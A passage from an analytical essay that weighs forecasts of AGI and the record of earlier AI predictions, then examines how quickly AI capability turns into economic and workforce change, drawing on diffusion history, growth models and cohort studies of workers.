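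A survey's forecast also depends on who answers it. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues. Company researchers know more about the newest systems, but they also have more to gain if people believe AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues warn that the firms spending most on AI are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so their spending is not independent support for their predictions. Hassabis has acknowledged that he made some of his language urgent partly to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI more seriously.

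Finally, some answers are out of date. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Its median had moved from 2047 to 2042 in the year before that survey. If researchers had kept moving their dates earlier by five years each year, the median would now be about 2032, the same as on Metaculus. Nobody knows whether they did, but anyone who cites 2042 as researchers' current view is using opinions from before most of the recent progress.

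### The record of earlier forecasts

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists many early forecasts that failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but this took until 1997. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. I. J. Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the robotics researcher Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010.

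The website lists only failed and open predictions, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. Even in a complete list, every dated forecast of AGI would be either failed or open as long as most people agree that AGI has not arrived. The record would look equally bad the day before AGI arrived. It is good evidence that experts can be confident and wrong by decades, but weak evidence about whether the current forecasts are wrong too.

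A common explanation for these errors is wishful thinking. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She compared each predicted date with the year that colleague would turn seventy, and found that they matched. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at about the latest date they could still be alive to enjoy it.

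The evidence for the law was anecdotal. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* with 95 predictions of AI from a database of 257. The law did not hold, because many of the predicted dates were well before or well after the predictor's expected death. Von Foerster doesn't fit it either, since his doomsday was the date of his 115th birthday. The law is also of little use for judging recent forecasts, because a date such as 2028 for AGI falls within the expected lifetime of nearly every adult, whatever the forecaster hopes.

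Armstrong and Sotala did find that forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they made the forecast, a pattern Sarma and colleagues describe as a moving horizon. The dataset was small, and AI Impacts' later surveys have not followed the pattern. Their median was 45 years ahead in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Eight years of that drop came from the passage of time, but researchers also moved the date itself 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042, which suggests that they were responding to what AI could do.

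Shorter-range forecasts have a mixed record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct: that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too optimistic about AI, including Hinton's prediction that it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

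Todd reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a wider set of forecasts. He compared the predictions of superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself with about 18 months of progress. Most people expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, while AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks their forecasts would have been fairly accurate if they had allowed six to eighteen months for everything they expected in six.

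His own results show how large the errors were:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It had reached 94 percent by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23 percent by the end of 2026. AI had reached 53 percent a year before that.

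These predictions were already more optimistic than those of most people on the same Forecasting Research Institute panel. Todd blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly expected it to slow partway back to the older trend. He also misread low scores. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent, so AI can score near zero on a test shortly before mastering it.

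Forecasters also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Of the three stages, they underestimated capability and, to some extent, deployment, but not transformation.

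The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with the company's AI model, Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the proof passed the main technical checks by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, but the Clay Institute has not yet recognized it. If either result stands, the median forecast was about 28 years too late, although a skeptic could object that a mathematician working with AI is not the same as AI solving the problem alone.

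*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, is a more detailed forecast. It describes month by month how AI might come to automate its own development. Todd cites a later review by the AI Futures Project, which found that events had moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event the scenario dates to April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between about June 2027 and February 2028. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

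This is an impressive result for such a specific forecast, especially because the scenario described the authors' most likely path, not their median. (The most likely date comes before the median if delays can be long but an early arrival can be only slightly early.) But the authors belong to the group that graded it, and the easier part of the scenario has come first. Its most dramatic events, in which AI takes over research and progress accelerates sharply, are still to come. A forecaster could be right about revenue and benchmarks until the end of 2026 and still be wrong about everything after that.

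The grading method also affects who looks accurate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. By May 2026, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved. Within Anthropic, his forecast was wrong mainly by some months, though it was further off for the software industry as a whole. The *State of AI Report* gives partial credit and grades its previous year's ten predictions as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

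People have often expected human-level AI too early, while recent panels have expected particular test results too late. Both mistakes can happen at once because passing a test may require much less than people assume. Many early researchers thought a machine would need general intelligence to play championship chess, but Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without it. AI could likewise score highly on FrontierMath well before it can run a laboratory or a school.

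This is less of a problem for premise 2 than for forecasts of AGI, since coding and mathematics are close to the work of AI research. The record therefore gives some reason to move the slower panels' dates earlier. AI could plausibly speed up AI research greatly in 2027, but this is far from certain. By the early 2030s it is probably more likely than not, since the Metaculus median for a broader capability is 2032 and the later medians come partly from old answers or very demanding definitions. These odds are enough to take premise 2 seriously, though experts have been wrong so often that a delay of ten or fifteen years would not be surprising.

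Zvi argues that if 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, those who warned of one should lose only a little credibility, though some people will say they have lost all of it. He compares them with the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99 percent sure that Hillary Clinton would win. Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 1 in 3 chance of happening within a year, another gives it 5 percent, and you trust them equally. Your confidence that the first forecaster is the better guide should fall from 50 to about 41 percent if nothing happens, and rise to about 87 percent if the event occurs. If both repeated their forecasts every year and nothing happened for five years, it should fall to about one in seven.

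## How fast AI capability becomes social change

Most earlier inventions spread slowly, which gives some reason to doubt Premise 3, that new AI capabilities will soon change work and institutions. If AI also spreads slowly, even an early breakthrough could leave people time to adapt.

### Why earlier technologies took decades

The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's invention and its wide use. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This delay was shorter for newer technologies, such as personal computers and the internet, than for steamships and railways. The average covers many poor countries, so rich ones usually waited less. But the average measures only the time until a technology arrives in a country, and most firms and households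 may start using it much later.

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains why American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and didn't supply half until about 1920.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The big gains came when each machine got its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and move into lighter, single-story buildings. But this required new factories, engineers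 who knew how to design them, and owners willing to scrap equipment that still worked. Productivity in American manufacturing surged only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Liang Jie (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu, notes that the gains didn't appear in the statistics until the mid-1990s.

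Unlike electricity, AI reaches people through phones, computers and networks they already have, which removes much of the wait for wiring. Organizations still need time to reorganize, which took up most of the time in David's account.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly too. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They separate three processes. Invention produces methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion happens as people and organizations adopt the products and change how they work. AI companies can speed up invention and innovation, but habits, laws and the structure of organizations limit the speed of diffusion.

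A high test score also doesn't guarantee a useful product. In his slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan stresses the gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably. One example in the essay is a tool that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Where mistakes can do this much harm, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to trail capability by decades.

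Narayanan and Kapoor's view gained many readers after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and disappointed people who had expected more. They called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Their thesis doesn't depend on AI being weak, so the quality of a single model is no reason to accept or reject it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique, suggests that their original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on how fast AI spreads.

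They describe their position as a worldview and admit that it can seem almost tautological to people who hold it. No new model could count against such a view, so it needs some other test. The obvious one is how quickly organizations adopt AI and what they gain from it.

### Fast users and slow firms

People have taken up AI very quickly. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users four years after its release, or about one person in seven. But the Census Bureau's survey found that only 22 percent of American firms use AI, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. At that pace, half would use it in a little under five years, though adoption often speeds up partway through.

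Neither number measures how much people rely on AI. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as a weekly user, and a firm can count as an adopter if it uses AI in one small part of its business. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Usage has surely grown since then, but the survey shows how large the difference can be between how many people use AI and how much they use it.

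The effects on output are smaller still. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent.

A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) helps explain why. They found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but raised software releases by only 30 percent. Before a release, people must also decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose that coding is 36 percent of this work and becomes 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes

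0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of its former time, so the team can release 30 percent more. The real figures need not have arisen this way, but the example shows how a large gain in one task shrinks on its way to the customer.

Individuals adopt AI faster than organizations. A student can start using a chatbot tonight, check the answer herself and stop if it doesn't help. A bank must first decide what customer data the system may see, who is responsible for its errors, how it will connect to old software and which jobs will change, and any department can delay the others. *AI anxiety*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, adds that firms spend heavily on data systems, compliance and retraining before they gain much, so measured output can fall at first, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. One would therefore expect flat profits early in a successful adoption as well as in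 a failed one.

### How the remaining human work limits growth

Even after firms adopt AI, the economy may not grow much faster, for a reason Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some goods very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things that still need human labor, where productivity rises slowly. An economy can therefore keep automating new tasks every year and still grow at a constant rate.

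A simple case makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose that people want all goods in fixed proportions, and that workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain. If AI does a share s of all work at no cost, output becomes 1/(1 − s) times as large:

| Share of work AI does | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

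Most of the growth comes when automation is nearly complete. Automating the first half of all work doubles output, and so does going from 90 to 95 percent. An economy could therefore look fairly ordinary for years while AI took over much of the work, and then grow very quickly if AI came close to doing all of it.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, applies similar reasoning to manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20 percent of the American and British economies. By its calculation, doubling productivity in these industries would raise total output by only 20 percent, even if people bought twice as much of what the industries produce. If people kept buying these products in the same proportion to everything else, the gain would be 11 percent. But the article also assumes that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality.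 People who expect an explosion reject that assumption.

Charles Jones calls the tasks that remain "weak links". In Jones (2026), *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he argues that they will slow AI's effects without stopping them. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, he thinks annual growth could exceed 5 percent, compared with the usual 2 percent or so, but this may take decades. (Jones finished the article before he went to work for Anthropic in June 2026.)

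In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. Standard growth theory allows it, but only if several things happen together. AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what it automates. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest. Cyberattacks would have to do little economic damage, and AI research would have to speed up technology in general.

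Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would make people about twice as rich in 15 years. They have also bet that real American output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. Growth of 12 percent would refute their argument, but they would not lose the bet.

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. Part of this gap matters less for adaptation than it seems to, because growth that an economist would call moderate could still force many people to change jobs. In the simple case above, if the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI and AI raises this to 4.5 percent for 15 years, AI would take over about 30 percent of all work, and nearly a third of the labor force would have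 to do something else.

Much of that change could happen through retirement. If one worker in forty retires each year, 37.5 percent do so in 15 years, and new workers could choose the work that remains. This would go smoothly only if the losses were spread across many occupations. If one occupation disappeared in those 15 years, more than six in ten of its original workers would still be of working age.

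Adapting in four years would be much harder. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) details the scenarios that Clark cited in his lecture. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labor's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Only about 10 percent of workers would retire in those four years. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. Ordinary retirement and job changes could easily absorb that.

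### Signs of a singularity in economic data

William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, proposed in 2015 that economists look for signs of an approaching singularity in national statistics. If computers could easily replace other inputs, including people, productivity growth should speed up, the owners of capital should receive a growing share of income, and computing should make up more and more of total investment. Most of his tests were negative, and the trends consistent with a singularity were so slow that it would be about a century away or more. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018) summarizes his finding that productivity had long been weak and unemployment showed no systematic rise.

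Newer figures support much the same conclusion. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, between 2002 and 2024 American output grew by more than 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. In the first three quarters of 2026, growth averaged 2.3 percent. Powell's *Dutch Disease and the Emasculation Risks of American AI* cites an estimate by the research firm Morningstar that investment in technology and AI contributed almost half of this growth. J.P. Morgan puts the contribution at about half a percentage point after subtracting imported equipment.

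Investment also differs from the growth Nordhaus was looking for, because building a data center adds to output whether or not anyone later does useful work with it. His tests therefore still show no economic singularity, but they are late indicators, because AI can affect national productivity only after organizations adopt it.

Robin Hanson adds a more specific test in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*. If AI makes programmers much more productive, he expects the total wages paid to programmers to rise noticeably, and they have not. He compares an AI industry that excels only at mathematics and coding to a country that trains everyone in mathematics and tries to live by selling mathematical advice to the world, which wouldn't find enough customers. But his test works only if people want a lot more software when it gets cheaper. If they want only a little more, firms will spend less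 on programmers even though each one produces more.

### Falling prices and the demand for computing

In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin reposted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book because he thought it already contained the analysis that the debate over Moll and Imas needed. His argument depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when the price falls.

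If the price of computing is p and the price elasticity of demand is ε, the quantity people buy is proportional to p^(−ε), and their total spending to p^(1−ε). When the price halves, people buy about 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more if the elasticity is 1.5. If it is 0.5, they buy 41 percent more and spend 29 percent less. After ten halvings, spending would be 32 times as high in the first case and one thirty-second as high in the second.

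If the elasticity stays above one, computing takes over a growing share of the economy, and growth in those parts approaches the rate of progress in computing. Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005) gives the example of communications technology, which improved by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades until the rate jumped to about 70 percent around 1990 as the technology became digital. If the elasticity stays below one, computing becomes almost free, and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Steady growth of around 3 percent continues only if the elasticity is very close to one, which Quiggin calls a knife-edge.

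In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He returns to the argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), where he sees two possibilities for AI. Superintelligent agents could make AI grow until it takes over the economy, or AI could transform coding and mathematics but leave most other work unchanged. He now finds the second slightly more plausible, partly because a chart suggests that spending on AI use has leveled off, but he says nobody can tell for sure.

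That uncertainty is justified, because one flat stretch is weak evidence after the growth in AI revenue that surprised most forecasters earlier in 2026. The elasticity also depends on what AI can do. As answers to mathematical questions get cheaper, people may soon have all the answers they want, but an AI system that could run a warehouse would open up a new market.

### Whether AI could do the work of its own adoption

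People who expect rapid change can reply that history is a poor guide, because an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around itself. A very capable AI system could connect itself to a firm's old software, rewrite the procedures, prepare the compliance documents and train the staff. If it could do everything a remote employee does, the firm might not have to reorganize at all, because the system could start work as new employees do, by reading the manuals and asking colleagues.

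Cost would also stop being an obstacle fairly soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 or less in six years. They expect any work that still needs people to become a bottleneck, which would give firms more reason to automate it.

This reply works for delays caused by a shortage of skilled labor. If good factory designers had been as easy to copy as software, electrification would surely have taken less than forty years. The reply works less well for delays caused by physical limits. In *Citrini's Scenario Is A Great But Deeply Flawed Thought Experiment*, Zvi discusses a story in which AI pushes American unemployment above 10 percent by June 2028, and objects that there wouldn't be enough computing power for AI to spread that fast. Powell describes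 data centers competing with other industries for electricity and grid connections. Falling costs would ease the shortage of computing power, but power lines would still take years to build.

The reply is weakest where someone must give permission. Quiggin mentioned in 2005 that Kurzweil's book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as it would have taken by steamship. A commenter pointed out that the cause was legal, since Quiggin could have downloaded the book in minutes under the right publishing contract. Better computers would not have helped without that contract. An AI system could design a better way to run a hospital, but regulators would still want evidence from patients, and voters might not want the system to decide who gets treated.

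New firms can avoid some of these delays. In David's account, new and expanding industries were among the first to build factories around electric motors, because they had no old plant to scrap. A company that relies on AI from its first day could quickly take customers from older ones in software, translation or advertising, but it couldn't do the same to a court or a public school. If AI becomes as capable as the earlier premises suggest, Premise 3 is therefore plausible within about five years for work that people do on computers and sell in open markets. For public institutions and licensed professions, a decade or more seems likelier.

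That difference gives society less time to adapt than it appears to. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes treating AI like earlier technologies if labor markets, education and law adapt within years, and suspecting a real break if AI overwhelms them within months. But schools and legislatures are among the slowest adopters, and people in fast-changing industries depend on them for retraining and new rules. A school system that takes fifteen years to change protects its teachers' jobs for a while, but it can't offer timely retraining to a translator who loses her work within two years.

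### Harms that need no wide adoption

Slow adoption gives even less protection against deliberate harm. A drug company must persuade regulators, doctors and patients before an AI-designed medicine does any good, but a criminal can use a capable model without anyone's approval. In *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues* (October 2026), Krugman interviewed Azhar, a technology writer, about a recent hack of PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. Azhar said AI models had become good enough to find many weaknesses quickly and combine them in ways that human hackers hadn't. Such attacks can affect website owners whether or not they have adopted AI.

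In cybersecurity, slow adoption helps attackers. One group can exploit a weakness as soon as it has the tools, while the defense works only after thousands of organizations have installed the fix. Hanson thinks strong coding AI will be less destabilizing if many companies sell similar abilities to most customers, because defenders can then buy them too. But a hospital that takes three years to approve new software would remain exposed long after protective tools went on sale.

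## How new generations of workers absorb a technology

Organizations that adopt a technology need people who can work with it. According to Premise 4, these people come mainly from new generations, while most older workers keep their existing skills until they retire. Economists can check this for jobs using census records, and the results vary by technology.

### How much of the workforce turns over

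In a simple model where working lives last 40 years and every cohort is the same size, newcomers replace one worker in forty each year. People who start work after the end of 2026 would make up 45 percent of the workforce by the start of 2045 and 57.5 percent by the start of 2050. If the intelligence explosion that Kokotajlo expects came before 2029, they would make up at most 5 percent when it happened.

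Older workers can learn too. If a share s of those who still lack the new skills learns them each year, and every newcomer arrives with them, the share of the workforce that has them after t years is

1 − (1 − t/40) × (1 − s)^t.

| Date | Forecast for about that time | Only newcomers learn | 5% of the others learn each year | 10% of the others learn each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | AGI, at the later end of Hassabis's range | 7.5% | 21% | 33% |
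| End of 2032 | First general AI system, on Metaculus | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Start of 2045 | People merge with machines, according to Kurzweil | 45% | 78% | 92% |
| Start of 2050 | AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, if it arrives before 2100 | 57.5% | 87% | 96% |

In the three years to the end of 2029, how far the skills spread would depend almost entirely on how many older workers switched to the new technology. Even if one in ten switched each year, two-thirds of the workforce would still lack the skills.

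A late date gives people time to adapt only if they can tell fairly early what to learn, and the figures for the later dates assume that they can. Students who begin a four-year degree in 2027 will start work in 2031, so they have to guess what employers will want by then. If the skills needed for advanced AI became clear only at the start of 2040, and the courses took four years, newcomers with the right training would make up 2.5 percent of the workforce at the start of 2045 instead of 45 percent.

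### Why older workers sometimes switch

In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) explain why older workers move into new kinds of work in some periods and not in others. When a technology makes certain jobs more productive, existing workers can move into them from other jobs, taking their skills with them, or young people can train for them before starting work. Older workers can move quickly, but newly trained entrants arrive only as fast as younger cohorts replace older ones.

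How much each group contributes depends on skill specificity, or how much the skills the technology needs differ from the skills workers already have. In a summary of their work, Adão and colleagues give the example of a craftsman in the early 1900s who could use his manual and technical abilities on the new factory machines. Software development in 1980, by contrast, had little in common with most existing jobs.

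Their model expresses this in one equation. For a generation that entered the workforce at a given time, the supply of labor to the new technology, relative to the rest of the economy, is

x = η·w + ψ·q.

Here w is the wage advantage that the new jobs offer today, and q is the value, when the generation enters the workforce, of all the wage advantages it expects over its working life. All three quantities are percentage differences from their long-run levels. The short-run elasticity η is the percentage by which the labor supply rises immediately when the wage advantage rises by 1 percent. It is small when skills are highly specific. The other elasticity, ψ, measures how readily young people change their training when lifetime prospects change. People who have already trained can respond only through η·w.

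Lifetime prospects affect who retrains because training costs a lot at the start and pays off slowly. Suppose the new jobs pay $10,000 a year more, and learning the skills costs $100,000 in fees and lost pay. At an interest rate of 2 percent, the extra pay is worth about $274,000 to someone with 40 working years ahead, but only about $73,000 to someone with eight. The younger person therefore gains by training and the older one loses, even if both would learn equally well.

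Older and younger workers also affect each other through wages. If older workers can easily move into the new jobs, they keep the wage advantage of those jobs small, and young people have less reason to train for them. If older workers can't move easily, employers compete for the few qualified people, the advantage grows and lasts longer, and more young people train for the new jobs. When skills are highly specific to a technology, the economy therefore depends on young people to adopt it, and the change takes decades.

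### Factories after 1900 and computers after 1980

Adão and colleagues tested this on US census data for men aged 16 to 64. They rated each occupation by how many of its workers were in industries that used the new technology heavily. After 1900, they included all of manufacturing in this group because electricity and assembly lines were raising productivity there, so machinists and toolmakers ranked high. For the years after 1980, they used each industry's spending on information technology, which put scientists, instructors and managers near the top.

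Employment shifted quickly toward manufacturing occupations after 1900, and the shift was already large by 1920. Men over 30 moved almost as readily as younger men, whose response was only 21 percent larger over the 40 years to 1940. The wage advantage of manufacturing hardly rose between 1900 and 1930, which is consistent with workers being able to move in easily.

After 1980, by contrast, pay in the occupations that relied on information technology rose fast within the first decade, but their relative employment grew only after 2000. The shift over four decades was half as large as the earlier one and came almost entirely from workers under 30. Among older men, it was too small to distinguish from zero. Employment in these occupations also grew more among the young in all 17 developed countries for which Adão and colleagues had data.

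The early rise in pay rules out the simplest explanation for the delay, that firms were just slow to adopt computers. Wages would then have risen slowly too, but employers were paying more for these workers two decades before many more people did the work. Moving was also probably harder in 1900, when a factory job often meant leaving the countryside for a city.

To measure skill specificity, Adão and colleagues compared the tasks in each pair of occupations, divided into manual, routine and cognitive ones. If an occupation consists of these tasks in shares a₁, a₂ and a₃, and another in shares b₁, b₂ and b₃, the distance between them is

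D = a₁·ln(a₁/b₁) + a₂·ln(a₂/b₂) + a₃·ln(a₃/b₃).

A hypothetical job that is 70 percent cognitive, 20 percent routine and 10 percent manual has a distance of about 0.02 from a job with shares of 60, 25 and 15 percent, and about 0.63 from one with shares of 20, 30 and 50 percent. By this measure, the jobs that grew with information technology were much further from other jobs than the manufacturing jobs had been. In occupations with unusually distant tasks, the technology raised pay more than in other occupations but barely raised employment.

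The evidence has some gaps. Nobody recorded the tasks of most jobs in 1900, so Adão and colleagues applied the later task ratings to both periods. They left out women, whose working lives changed greatly after 1980. Their age groups also don't follow the same people, since nearly all the "older" men of 2019 were in their mid-twenties or younger in 1980. But a separate analysis by birth cohort gave the same result. Changes that affected all cohorts in a given period explained almost all the movement into manufacturing jobs, while differences between cohorts explained the movement into computer-intensive jobs.

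Premise 4 is therefore true of information technology and false of early twentieth-century manufacturing. But the census is taken every ten years, so "fast" here means within a decade or two. That would be fast enough if AGI arrived in 2050 after a long lead-up. The census data are little help in judging whether older workers could switch within three years, because no technology in either period required them to.

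### What the wait costs

Adão and colleagues used their model to estimate how much people lose when adjustment is slow. They assumed that people have about 36 working years left at age 29, and that students become about 0.4 percent more likely to choose a field when its expected relative earnings rise by 1 percent, a figure from an experiment with college students. The model closely matches what happened after 1980 if the short-run elasticity is zero, so that no older worker can switch. Changing only that elasticity, to a very large value, makes the model match what happened after 1900.

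In the version with zero elasticity, people alive when the technology arrived could expect to miss half of the eventual shift in employment, averaged over their lifetimes. Raising the elasticity from 0 to 3 halves the part they miss and cuts the welfare loss from the slow transition by about a third. That loss is the difference between what people gain from the technology and what they would gain if the economy adjusted at once, and it falls mostly on the generations that live through the change.

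Reducing the loss by a third helps but leaves most of it in place, even though an elasticity of 3 means that older workers respond strongly to higher pay. The model probably also understates the stakes, because everyone in it always has work. It therefore leaves out the loss to, for example, a translator who loses her job and can't find another.

The transition in the model is faster if older workers can retrain, but slower if people learn partly from others, because a new skill is then harder to pick up while few people have it. Adão and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that differences in tasks explain the whole gap between the two periods.

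They think workers could adapt to AI either quickly or slowly. Language models may be fairly easy to use with existing skills, since anyone who can describe a task can ask for help with it, so workers might adapt faster than they did to computers. More advanced uses of AI may need highly specific skills, in which case young people would again account for most of the change. In their model, an early sign that the transition is likely to be slow is that pay rises in the jobs that benefit from AI but few older workers move into them.

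Both possibilities assume that the technology creates demand for some human skills. If AI could do the new jobs too, no form of training would help much.

### Telephone operators and early factory wages

An economy can adjust well to a new technology even when the workers it displaces do badly. In the early 1900s, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the country's telephone network, which eliminated most of these jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that adopted mechanical switching at different times.

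Feigenbaum and Gross found that later cohorts of young women were as likely to have work as earlier ones. Clerical and service jobs, some of them in new lines of work, grew enough to make up for the lost telephone operator jobs. Women who were already operators fared worse. Census records linked across a decade show that, ten years later, they were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

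The automation of telephone operating was a literal case of cohort replacement, and it harmed the women who already had the jobs. AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work because, as Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, almost every other activity in the company depended on how operators connected calls. The change came city by city and removed a single occupation. If AI removed many kinds of office work at once, the clerical jobs that absorbed later cohorts might be shrinking too.

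A new generation of workers may learn to use a technology without sharing in its gains. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, while real wages rose by only about 12 percent. If a working life lasted 40 years, the whole workforce would have turned over one and a half times. Allen attributes the gap more to capital than to skills. Industry needed a great deal of investment, and the profits that paid for it took a growing share of income. If he is right, faster training would not have helped British workers much, and wages can lag long after people have learned to use a technology.

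Other work supports a mixed view of premise 4. Hobijn, who measured diffusion lags with Comin, also worked with Todd Schoellman and Alberto Vindas on a study of how workers move between sectors as economies develop. Adão and colleagues cite it as one of the studies in which both the movement of existing workers and the choices of new ones mattered. Researchers have to establish separately for each technology which of the two matters more.

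### The missing first job

In the model, young people train for the new work and then do it. In reality, they also need an employer to hire them before they have experience, because they can learn much of the work only on the job. If AI does the tasks that employers used to give beginners, employers may not hire them, and the usual way of adapting could fail.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for signs of this in records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed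 jobs was therefore

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 percent

lower than if it had kept pace. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025.

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed group. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more of them.

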